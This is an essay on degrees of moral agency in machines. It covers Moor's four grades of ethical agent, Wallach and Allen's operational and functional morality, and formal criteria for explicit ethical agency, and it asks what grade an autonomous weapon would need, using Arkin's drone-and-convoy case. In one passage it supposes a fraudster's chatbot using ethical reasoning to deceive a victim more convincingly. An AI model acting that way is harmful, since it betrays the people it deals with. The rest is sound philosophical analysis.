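# Degrees of moral agency in machines, and which degree a lethal weapon would need

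## What is being graded, and what an autonomous weapon decides

Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, as distinct from merely causing good or bad results. Western philosophers long reserved it for human beings. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and engineers have asked whether machines could have it to some degree, and they have proposed scales for grading it. At the bottom are devices that happen to affect people for better or worse, and at the top are agents with the understanding of an adult human. Armed forces already deploy weapons that select and attack targets after a person has switched them on. People who disagree about those weapons often disagree about how much moral agency, if any, a machine would need before being allowed to attack people.

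### Agents, patients and artificial moral agents

An agent is something that acts. A dog that tears open a tent is acting, while a rock that rolls downhill and flattens one is not. A moral agent is an agent whose conduct is governed by moral standards, so it makes sense to say that it ought to have acted differently. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as comparatively uncontroversial that being subject to such standards involves being answerable for one's behaviour under them, since this is part of the concept of moral agency. The controversy is over which beings are moral agents and what they must have inside them to qualify.

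A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) borrows the philosopher Shelly Kagan's formula that a moral patient matters "in its own right, for its own sake". An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers normally assume that every moral agent is also a patient, as Müller notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Enemy soldiers in war are lawful targets, but they remain moral patients, so an attack on them needs a justification, just as an attack that endangers civilians does.

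An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to act on moral considerations, or one that someone describes as able to do so. Müller explains that the term, in a demanding sense, means a machine with rights and responsibilities, but that in a weaker sense, which borrows "agent" from software engineering, it implies neither.

"Autonomous" is ambiguous in the same way. Engineers call a system autonomous to the degree that it works without human control, so a robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous. Many moral philosophers treat autonomy as the basis of personhood and responsibility, and in that sense the vacuum cleaner has no autonomy. According to Müller, a responsible being must have autonomy, but a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. An "autonomous weapon" is autonomous in the engineer's sense, so the name implies nothing about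 its moral standing.

### Causing harm, being accountable for it, being responsible for it

A landmine that kills a farmer has caused a death, but it is not to blame, and reproaching it would be pointless. Causing harm is the weakest connection a thing can have to a bad outcome, and it requires no agency.

Responsibility, in the sense of being open to blame or praise, requires much more. Most accounts share at least three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out. The person's actions must be causally connected to the outcome, and she must usually have had some control over events. She must have known the possible consequences and been able to consider them. She must also have been free to act as she did, since we excuse people when others force them to act. Philosophers disagree about what that freedom is and whether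 humans have it, but few would claim that a present-day computer meets all three conditions.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes a middle position between being a cause and being to blame, by separating the morality of an agent's actions from the agent's responsibility for them. A search-and-rescue dog may save a life, and another dog may wreck someone's property. Both dogs are sources of morally charged actions, but we do not think them morally responsible, even though we correct a dog that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders call such an agent accountable and extend the idea to software. People can modify or delete a program that behaves badly, even when they cannot work out which human was at fault.

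*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* uses the words differently, treating "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalent, as everyday English often does. A more substantial concern comes from *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), which warns against mistaking censure for punishment. Deleting a program resembles a penalty only to someone who imagines that the program fears deletion. People who make that mistake may blame the machine and stop looking for the person who ought to answer for what happened. In practice, the two accounts are closer than they look, because in both of them humans direct the machine and carry the responsibility.

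Suppose a drone's missile strikes a hospital and kills people. The drone caused the deaths. It is accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense if its operators can ground it and correct its software. Whether it is responsible depends on whether it understood what it was doing and was free to do otherwise. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, and much of the argument about "killer robots" confuses them.

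### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Sensors register heat, shape, speed, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target such as a certain kind of military vehicle. Several states use much the same definition in treaty talks.

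This definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines, the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target their operator has already chosen, and software that only advises a commander. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, illustrates the boundary with a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within an area. Its owner can switch it off, but once it is on, the gun both selects and engages targets. The entry also denies that any existing weapon has anything like moral agency.

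Armed forces today typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. An operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, with more kinds of targets, swarms, and AI in the targeting process.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the previous edition of the same paper, rejects the word "decide" for such a weapon because a human being always takes the decision to launch it and carry out the attack. That is a claim about who is responsible for the attack, and it is open to dispute. But the ICRC also accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The machine's processing therefore settles these details after the last person has acted. "Decide" can refer to this without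 implying that the machine deliberates.

### Three rules and a convoy

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs what an attacker may do. Three of its rules matter most here.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds have put out of action.
- Proportionality: no one may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
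- Precaution: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Commanders add rules of engagement, which state when and where their own forces may fire. The rules can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has for many years used one case to show what these rules would demand of a machine. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, gives the current version. An armed drone flies a set route and is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside kill zones marked out before the mission. In the second zone, it detects a convoy and identifies it as enemy. A regional hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment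 building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi, stationary and clearly identifiable, is directly to the south. The drone's control software then tries to attack. Arkin devised the case to demonstrate the ethical governor, a software component that can block such an attack.

This hypothetical case is simplified by the assumption that the drone has identified the convoy correctly. In a real war, making that identification would be a large part of the difficulty. Even with it settled, an attacker would have to decide many things before firing.

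| Judgement | What it turns on | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Is the convoy inside the kill zone? | Position on a map | Measurement |
| Are these enemy military vehicles? | Match between sensor readings and a target profile | Measurement, with some chance of error |
| Has anyone in the convoy surrendered, or is anyone wounded or a medic? | The meaning of what people are doing | Interpretation |
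| Is anyone using the taxi or the apartments for military purposes? | Context and conduct over time | Interpretation |
| How far would each weapon's blast reach, and whom would it kill? | Physics, and an estimate of who is there | Measurement, with wide uncertainty |
| What is the destruction of this convoy worth today? | The commander's plan and the state of the battle | Military judgement |
| Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | A comparison of lives with military advantage | Moral judgement |
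| Is there a less harmful way, and what risk or delay is it worth accepting? | A search through options, then a weighing of costs | Measurement and moral judgement |
| Should the attack go ahead even if it is lawful? | Conscience, honour, effects after the war | Moral judgement |

Mistakes in the rows marked as measurement can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its Aegis defence system gave its crew better information. Mistakes of this kind are factual, and better sensors might reduce them.

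Measurement also involves moral choices. A recogniser may give a 95 per cent probability that the vehicles are military. That figure is an estimate of fact, but no sensor can determine whether it is high enough to justify firing a missile near a hospital. Somebody has to set the threshold, and that person chooses how many mistaken attacks to risk for the sake of the successful ones.

Proportionality shows the split most clearly. Suppose the drone can release its weapon from two positions. From the first, the blast would spare the taxi but have a one-in-ten chance of bringing down part of the apartment building, where forty people live. From the second, it would spare the building but certainly kill the taxi driver. If a collapse would kill all forty, the expected deaths are 0.1 × 40 = 4 from the first position and 1 from the second. A computer can do this sum faster than a person can. But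 ranking the options by expected deaths is already a moral choice, since some people would think it worse to kill one identified man for certain than to impose a small risk on forty. The sum also doesn't determine whether the driver's death is excessive in relation to a few trucks, because his death and the convoy's value have no natural common unit.

Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective needs. That is a different and easier test than weighing civilian harm against the value of the target. A very small bomb, no larger than the job required, could still kill too many civilians if the target were worth little.

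In the last row of the table, Arkin and colleagues go beyond the law and list considerations that could count against a lawful attack: honour; resentment that may produce new enemies after the war; cases of conscience, such as an armed child whom soldiers may lawfully shoot in self-defence; and what the political theorist Michael Walzer called double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that the attacker did not intend. Double intention requires attackers to actively try to reduce those deaths, and to make sacrifices to do so.

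A commander could make some of these judgements before take-off. The hospital and the apartment building are on the map, so she could draw the kill zone well clear of them. The ICRC holds that she must also be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike, throughout the area and period of operation, would be lawful. The taxi is harder to judge in advance because it was probably not there when she drew the zone, and nobody can know whether its driver will be asleep inside, sheltering in a doorway, or working as a lookout for the convoy. If no person looks again before the weapon is released, only the machine could make any judgement the taxi requires.

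### Two questions

One question is what grade of moral agency a machine can have. The answer depends on what machines are and what engineers can build, so it may change as the technology does. The other question is what grade a machine must have before it may be allowed to decide a case like the convoy. That question would remain even if everyone agreed about what the machine could do.

Even if a machine understood the convoy case as well as any officer, that understanding would not give it the authority to attack. A taxi driver is a full moral agent, but he has no authority to bomb a convoy, because that authority depends on his role and on who answers for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that even if people can build artefacts with the capacities of moral agents, they can still choose whether to do so.

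A low grade of moral agency does not by itself rule out a weapon either. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open water makes almost none of the moral decisions in the table, and few people would require it to have a conscience. How much moral agency a weapon needs may depend on which decisions its users leave to it when they launch it, as well as on its ability to kill.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Someone may conclude that only a being that can be blamed should decide whether to fire past a hospital at a convoy. If today's machines are not such beings, that conclusion is a reason to keep them away from the decision, but it is not evidence that no machine could ever become one.

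## Moor's four grades of ethical agent

Writers who grade machines by their moral capacities often start from a four-grade scheme by James Moor, who taught philosophy at Dartmouth College. He published it in 2006 in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, where he told computer scientists and engineers that they were already doing machine ethics of some kind, or soon would be, whether they knew it or not. Moor (2007) restated the scheme and defended it against objections in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

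An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a computerized watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockey. Owners of racing camels in the Gulf used to put boys on the camels, some of them slaves. In Qatar robots now do some of the riding, which reduces the demand for boys. A project page from the University of Oxford (2017) quotes a stronger claim, that every robot jockey means one Sudanese boy freed and sent home. The robot is an ethical-impact agent because of its effect on the boys, even though nothing in its design concerns slavery.

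An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Cockpit devices warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor calls these responses "designed reflexes" and describes them as a kind of built-in virtue that comes from hardware and programming, whereas a person's virtue comes from habit. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, add that such a machine has no explicit representation of ethical principles.

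An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what ought to happen in them. When principles conflict, it can find a resolution that fits the facts. In 2007 Moor had to take his example from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before acting: they must not harm humans or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless doing so breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless doing so breaks either of the other two. Moor thinks the laws are inadequate, since a robot that followed the first one literally might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. But the robots do reason from principles to actions, as this grade requires.

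A full ethical agent can also make ethical judgements about many kinds of situations, and can often justify them. In addition, it has consciousness, free will, and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Normal adult humans are Moor's main example.

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield writes that the step from the ethical-impact grade to the implicit grade is small, while the step to the explicit grade is much bigger and engineers are only beginning to take it. He sees a "huge gulf" between the explicit grade and the full grade, which would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

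### Unethical agents

Moor's grades describe how ethics comes to affect a machine's conduct, and a machine of any grade can behave badly. A virus can turn a home computer into a "spam zombie" that sends junk mail to thousands of people. Moor calls such a computer an implicit unethical agent because it has a vice in its design, as the cash machine has a virtue.

His oddest example is the "Goodman agent", a program that compares dates but has the millennium bug. It stores only the last two digits of each year, so it treats 2001 as earlier than 1999. Suppose a pharmacy uses the program to check whether medicines have expired. It protects patients through the 1990s, but in 2001 it passes a medicine that expired in 1999. Moor classes the program as an ethical-impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 rewrite for a general readership, he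 explains that he named it after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose best-known puzzle involves a colour word that switches from green to blue at a set date. Since the program's code did not change in 2000, "ethical" at this grade describes a machine's effects in particular circumstances, which cannot be judged from the code alone.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) argue that "ethical" changes meaning between Moor's implicit and explicit grades. At the implicit grade it means "in accordance with ethics", and its opposite is "unethical". A cash machine designed to steal bank details is unethical in this sense. At the explicit grade it means "concerned with ethics", and its opposite is "amoral". A car with seatbelts is amoral because it does not reason about what its safety features should be. They prefer to speak of two separate properties,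 ethical alignment and the capacity for ethical reasoning. An ethically aligned machine behaves in a way that adequately preserves the interests and values of the people it affects, while a machine with a capacity for ethical reasoning can solve ethical problems.

A machine can be capable of ethical reasoning without behaving well, and it can behave well without that capability. A fraudster's chatbot, for example, might work out what a victim would consider fair and use this to deceive her more convincingly. Moor also described unethical agents, which suggests he knew that a machine's grade did not guarantee good conduct. The objection does not undermine his scheme if we read it as ranking the ways ethics can enter a machine's workings, in which case a higher grade need not mean a safer machine.

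### Acting from ethics

Moor separates the explicit grade from the implicit one by saying that explicit agents act *from* ethics, and not merely according to it. Kant draws a similar contrast. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because cheating is bad for business acts in accordance with duty, but he would act from duty only if he charged fairly because it was right. The cash machine lacks even the shopkeeper's business motive. It pays out the correct sum because a programmer wrote it that way, and neither the machine nor anyone else thinks about honesty when it pays.

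Two of Moor's remarks in 2007 blur this line. He says an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. If acting as if it had them is enough, a machine could reach the explicit grade by its behaviour alone, and it is hard to say what acting *from* ethics adds. He also says the difference between the two grades may sometimes be only a matter of degree, a remark he left out of the 2009 version.

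The cash machine illustrates why he might have said so. Suppose a bank starts with a fixed daily limit, then adds an exception for customers who have reported an emergency abroad. Next it delays unusual withdrawals by elderly customers who are on the phone, since fraudsters coach their victims that way, but lifts the delay if the customer insists. Finally it installs software that estimates, from past cases, how much weight to give a customer's freedom against her protection. The last version resolves a conflict between principles, unlike the first, but naming one update that made the difference would be arbitrary.

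Cave and colleagues offer a way to measure the degree. They define reasoning as processing information to solve a problem, and they count ethical reasoning as significant when the ethical problem is difficult for the machine, given its inputs and resources. For example, a machine might watch patients through a camera, infer their blood sugar and offer insulin when their blood sugar reaches a set level. Its factual problem is hard, but its ethical problem is trivial because it only has to apply one unambiguous rule. A healthcare robot has a harder ethical problem if it must learn from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect her refusal of medicine, because it has to find the rule itself. A machine can therefore be very sophisticated and still do almost no ethical reasoning, and this would be true of a weapon whose sophistication lay entirely in recognising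 vehicles.

### A sharper line, and a floor cleaner

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) tried to draw the boundary precisely. They object that Moor does not say what "ethical" refers to, and that he bases the distinction on a machine's internal logic, which regulators often cannot inspect. They take "ethical" to mean meeting a given set of expectations, and hold that an outside observer should be able to apply the distinction.

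On this account, explicit agency has two conditions. First, observers must have a theory of which actions are ethical that partly predicts what the machine does, and does so better than any other known theory. Second, they must be unable to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. An explicit agent complies, when it does, through its own decisions, whereas an implicit agent complies because it cannot do otherwise. An explicit agent might, for example, break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident.

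The distinction matters to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues because it affects liability. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, so ordinary product liability applies, however intelligent its other functions are. If a machine makes its own ethical decisions, a bad decision does not prove that the machine was defective. They think courts would then need something closer to the standard of due care for people.

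Their formal version starts from the set A of actions open to a machine at a given moment. An external ethical standard, β, permits some of these actions, Gβ, and treats some actions as ethically equivalent to others. The machine's own perspective, α, likewise has a permitted set, Gα, and its own equivalences. The set C contains the actions that would be evidence of a defect, because the manufacturer promised that the machine would not perform them. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues assume that any action equivalent to a permitted one under β is also permitted, and that no permitted action is a defect. The definitions are then:

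- A machine is implicitly ethical if β treats all the actions in Gα as equivalent, if C consists of exactly the actions outside Gα, and if everything in Gα is also in Gβ.
- A machine is explicitly ethical if Gα includes every action that β treats as equivalent to a member of Gα, if Gβ includes every action that α treats as equivalent to a member of Gβ, and if at least one action is outside both Gβ and C.

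No machine can meet the definitions of both implicitly and explicitly ethical. If a machine is implicitly ethical, any action outside Gβ is also outside Gα and therefore in C. An explicitly ethical machine must have at least one action that is outside Gβ but not in C.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. A very small program for such a cleaner is enough to test their definitions. The program reads a forward sensor. If something stands between the cleaner and the stairs, the cleaner stops or turns round; otherwise it drives on. With a toddler in the way, A contains three actions: stop, turn and drive on. The external standard permits stopping and turning, treats them as equivalent, and forbids driving on.

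| Version of the cleaner | Gα | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program above, with a guarantee that it will not drive on | Stop, turn | Drive on | Implicit |
| The same program, with no guarantee | Stop, turn | Empty | Explicit |
| A more cautious program that only ever stops, with the guarantee | Stop | Drive on | Neither |
| A program that picks an action at random, with no guarantee | Empty | Empty | Explicit |

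The first result is the intended one. The second is strange because the manufacturer has changed the cleaner's grade by withdrawing a promise, without changing the program. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do say that the difference lies in our expectations, not in the machine's construction. But withdrawing the promise does not give a floor cleaner the ability to reason about toddlers. They could reply that C covers whatever engineers can explain as a defect, promised or not, and at one point they describe it that way. The simple program would then stay implicit, since engineers could trace any accident to a faulty sensor. But a machine's grade would then depend on how well people understood the machine, and a good enough analysis could lower its grade.

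The third result excludes cautious devices such as Moor's cash machine, whose daily limit also blocks harmless withdrawals. The fourth result is the most damaging. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that observers should treat Gα as empty and use the external equivalences when they can find no ethical classification in a machine. The random cleaner then satisfies the first clause trivially and passes the other two, although it fails the informal requirement that a theory predict its behaviour. Requiring a non-empty Gα, drawn from observed conduct, would fix this. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call their classification preliminary.

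Their informal conditions are more plausible, but the line between implicit and explicit agents falls in a different place from Moor's. Moor's account allows an explicit agent to be perfectly predictable, whereas they class a machine as an implicit agent at best if someone can guarantee its compliance. They put an unmanned vehicle fitted with Arkin's ethical governor in the implicit grade.

### Consciousness, free will and other obstacles

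Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being, but that to settle for implicit ones was "to be content with too little", because robots with more autonomy would need more ethics in them. This advice makes sense only if a machine can be an explicit ethical agent without the features that define a full one.

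Moor argues about consciousness by comparison with chess. A chess computer is not conscious, but it can play because it receives the right information about the game and processes it well enough to make reasonable moves. Moor sees no reason why ethical decisions should require more. He treats free will in a similar way. A chess program's moves are causally determined, but nobody takes that as a reason to deny that it can play championship chess. He suggests that people worry about free will because humans are weak and self-interested, and have to overcome temptation to act well. Engineers might build robots without these temptations, and such robots would be more like angels than like us.

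Chess is a convenient comparison because a good move is good whoever makes it and for whatever reason. The worth of some moral acts, however, depends on who performs them and why. An apology with all the right words may still be worth little if the speaker feels no regret. Moor's analogy supports the claim that an unconscious machine could reach correct decisions, but it gives less support to the claim that it could act *from* ethics, which is how he describes the explicit grade.

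Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that the contents of its mental states are available for reasoning and memory. The paper examines four capacities that moral agency plausibly requires: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Intentional action, for instance, needs beliefs, desires and intentions. But believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. On Semler's view, possessing a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways, which also need not involve feeling. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems meet these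 standards.

If Semler is right, Moor was too cautious, because an unconscious being could act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Even the highest grade would then not require consciousness. Many philosophers disagree, and Semler cites several who hold that moral judgement has a felt quality, or that nobody can understand wrongness without having experienced moral emotions.

Moor also considers four more practical obstacles.

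- There may be no algorithm for ethics. He replies that people manage without one, so a robot could use whatever procedure people use, and it need not be perfect to be competent.
- Nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. He replies that people could hold it causally responsible and repair it.
- Robots lack empathy and so may overlook what people need. Engineers might compensate by giving them a theory of human needs, including the behaviour that reveals those needs.
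- Computers lack common sense. Moor thought this probably the most serious objection, because the computers of 2007 worked best in well-defined domains. He could reply only that robots were improving, and that in a limited set of situations they might do well enough.

### Competent to decide, and fit to decide

Even if a robot overcomes all these obstacles and makes good ethical decisions of a certain kind, Moor says that we still have to ask whether it is appropriate to let the robot make them. A robot may be competent to decide what a woman should eat for her next meal, but she would probably prefer to choose for herself, and she would be justified. Competence is not enough for human beings either, since we do not usually let other adults make our ethical decisions for us.

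Moor thinks the argument can also favour the machine. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans, the people in charge of relief failed to coordinate information and supplies. Robots are very good at keeping track of information, and in a future disaster they might decide whom to help first more competently and fairly than people would. Where humans are too biased or incompetent, there could be a good ethical argument for replacing them.

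Besides the quality of human decisions, the two examples differ in who has a claim to decide. The woman has a special claim to choose her dinner because it is hers, and this claim excludes a human stranger as much as a robot. The survivors of a hurricane have no such claim to decide who gets the first truck of water, since somebody has to decide for all of them. Killing in war does not resemble either case very closely. The driver of a taxi parked beside an enemy convoy does not choose whether to be bombed, even when a human officer decides. Anyone who thinks a competent machine unfit to make that decision therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to the officer, and Moor does not supply one. In 2009 he mentioned drones and "battle bots" operating near civilians as a reason to give robots more ethical capabilities, but he did not discuss whether they would be fit to decide whom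 to kill.

The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems into risk tiers, largely by their intended use, and sets duties for each tier. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, compares these tiers with Moor's grades. He concludes that the grades remain a useful baseline but cannot be used to determine who is responsible when an adaptive system does something nobody foresaw. He places most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, at the implicit grade, because their designers hard-coded the safety constraints. That description fits a content filter better than a language model, which acquires much of its safety behavior in training.

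Czyszczoń would keep the four grades and add a matrix that rates a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. He would also consider the people and institutions around it. He recommends the matrix for autonomous weapons, among other systems, but it has no tested thresholds. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so comparison with it offers little guidance on weapons law. One of his two examples is also inaccurate. He writes that a Cruise robotaxi fatally injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but she survived. His underlying complaint is fair, because a cash machine and a medical device may both be implicit ethical agents and still need very different supervision. But Moor did not offer his grades as a guide to how strictly to regulate a machine, and his separate question about fitness can account for the differences in use that concern Czyszczoń.

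### Wandmacher's bright line

A more radical critic would remove most of the scheme by drawing a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else. Moor considered this view in 2006. Its supporters might argue that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, or that no machine could ever have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor answered that both arguments leave machine ethics possible.

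Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends the argument that only full ethical agents are agents, and contends that Moor failed to refute it. In his view, a machine that merely models moral behaviour, or that people can use in morally charged ways, is not even a weaker kind of agent. Unlike those who think machines can never qualify, he thinks there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents.

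It is hard to justify calling things in Moor's lowest grade agents. A watch does not act in any sense that would separate it from a rock rolling downhill, and calling it an agent adds nothing to the observation that it has effects. Philip Brey (2014) suggests ascribing important moral roles to artefacts but not moral agency, so that people can still study how a device shapes conduct and outcomes.

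Moor defends the explicit grade with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a complex system by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. We say that a word processor corrects our spelling because it "believes" we have made a mistake, and this usually predicts its behaviour better than studying its circuits would. Moor thinks observers could likewise predict how an explicit ethical robot would act from its beliefs about ethical principles, its understanding of the facts and its desire to do right. John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, goes further and argues that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. His requirements include significant independence from programmers and operators, and behaviour that people can explain only by ascribing to the robot an intention to do good or harm.

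The obvious reply from Wandmacher's side is that talking about a machine as if it had intentions can be useful without showing that it has them. Cave and colleagues distinguish two senses of intentionality. In the instrumental sense, a robot vacuum cleaner has beliefs and desires if ascribing them helps to explain its behaviour. In the realist sense, it would need capacities such as understanding and consciousness, which it almost certainly lacks. They report that many philosophers think instrumental intentionality is not enough for any important rights or responsibilities. They propose speaking of "machines" instead of "agents", and asking separately whether a machine is ethically aligned, whether it can reason about ethics, and whether it has responsibilities or rights.

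Much of Moor's scheme still holds under this change of vocabulary. A cash machine differs from a robot that weighs a patient's health against her refusal of medicine, whatever we call them. But if Wandmacher is right, the robot has no partial moral agency that might justify giving it partial authority to decide. It would be a more capable device, and its users would have to justify relying on it as they would with any other device.

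## Operational and functional morality

Moor's grades do not account for how much a machine does unsupervised, so a cash machine and an unmanned aircraft that searches for targets could both be implicit ethical agents. In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen proposed a scheme that does account for it.

Their scheme places machines on two axes, autonomy in the engineer's sense and sensitivity, or how far a machine can take moral considerations into account. Machines low on both axes have operational morality, which means designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and fix its responses in advance. Machines further along have functional morality, which means the machine itself must assess moral considerations and respond to them. Machines high on both axes have full moral agency. Wallach's article *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*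 adds that there are many gradations between the three.

### Four machines on two axes

A hammer has no autonomy and no sensitivity, since it does nothing until someone swings it. A thermostat has a little of each, according to Yale Scientific, a student magazine that wrote its account of the scheme with Wallach's help. It responds to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately. By that standard the thermostat has no sensitivity, because it registers only the temperature and not the danger a cold room may pose to a frail tenant.

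An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy, since it can keep an airliner level for hours in changing winds while the crew does other things. Its sensitivity is low, because it works within safety limits that engineers chose and cannot detect that a passenger is ill and needs a gentler descent.

A medical ethics adviser is the reverse, because it deals only with moral considerations but leaves the decision to a clinician. Michael and Susan Anderson's team built one to help clinicians with informed consent, the requirement that patients understand and agree to their treatment. Wallach's article warns that such an adviser could gain autonomy without any change to its software. Doctors may hesitate to overrule it if a patient's lawyer could later retrieve a record of its recommendation. If they always follow its advice, the adviser is in practice making the decisions, so its place on the autonomy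 axis depends partly on how people use it.

| Machine | Autonomy | Sensitivity | Region | Moor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | Bottom of the scale | Ethical-impact agent at most |
| Thermostat | Slight | None, or slight on a loose definition | Operational | Ethical-impact agent, or implicit if it has built-in safety limits |
| Autopilot | High | Low | Functional, to some degree | Implicit |
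| Medical ethics adviser | Low | High, within one field | Functional | Explicit |

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) interprets Wallach and Allen as hinting that a machine's ethical sensitivity depends on its autonomy. The adviser is evidence against a strict dependence. Engineers can increase either property without the other, so the scheme needs two axes.

### When designers can no longer predict

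A machine leaves the operational region when its designers can no longer predict what it will encounter or what it will do. Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, describes this as a threshold beyond which the machine will have to process moral considerations itself when it chooses what to do.

In a talk that the Carnegie Council published, Wallach contrasts closed contexts, where designers can work out the challenges beforehand, with open ones, where they can't. The designers of a robot that cares for the elderly can expect some patients to refuse their medicine, and can program a response. They are less likely to have planned for a patient who refuses because her neighbour has just collapsed after taking the same pills.

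In other cases the difficulty is that the machine is hard to predict. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that hundreds of engineers in different companies may contribute parts to one system, so that nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Allen experienced a minor automated judgement when he drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged his account as suspicious because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home, with no spending in between. A human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

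Designers who cannot predict a machine's every action still keep its morality operational if they can guarantee that it will stay within acceptable limits wherever people use it. A chess programmer, for example, does not know what move the program will make but can guarantee that the move will be legal. Allen and colleagues describe a related condition, "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted.

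The boundary between operational and functional morality depends on whether a machine's designers foresaw the situations it meets, not on whether they programmed its ethics. A program that applies a written principle to cases nobody foresaw has functional morality, even though a programmer wrote the principle. Conversely, a machine that learned its behaviour from examples could have operational morality if its designers had checked its response to every situation it could meet. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) makes a similar distinction, assigning operational morality to search engines, whose design reflects their engineers' values, and functional morality to assistants that follow hard-wired ethical rules in open environments.

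### A need that autonomy creates

For Wallach and Allen, functional morality is mainly an answer to a safety problem. Wallach (2013), in *Engineering for Responsibility*, quotes the computer scientist Rosalind Picard: "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards." Designers can do the moral thinking themselves as long as they can foresee the situations a machine will meet. Once they can't, nobody will do that thinking unless the machine does some of it at the time.

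Allen and colleagues compare an autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm with a toaster that catches fire. Neither is to blame, but in the complex system that is not enough to protect people. To minimise harm, the system has to detect possible harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly. It can do this without being a real moral agent. Wallach (2010) says such machines might succeed even if nobody could ever hold them responsible for anything, just as chess programs win tournaments without getting credit for it.

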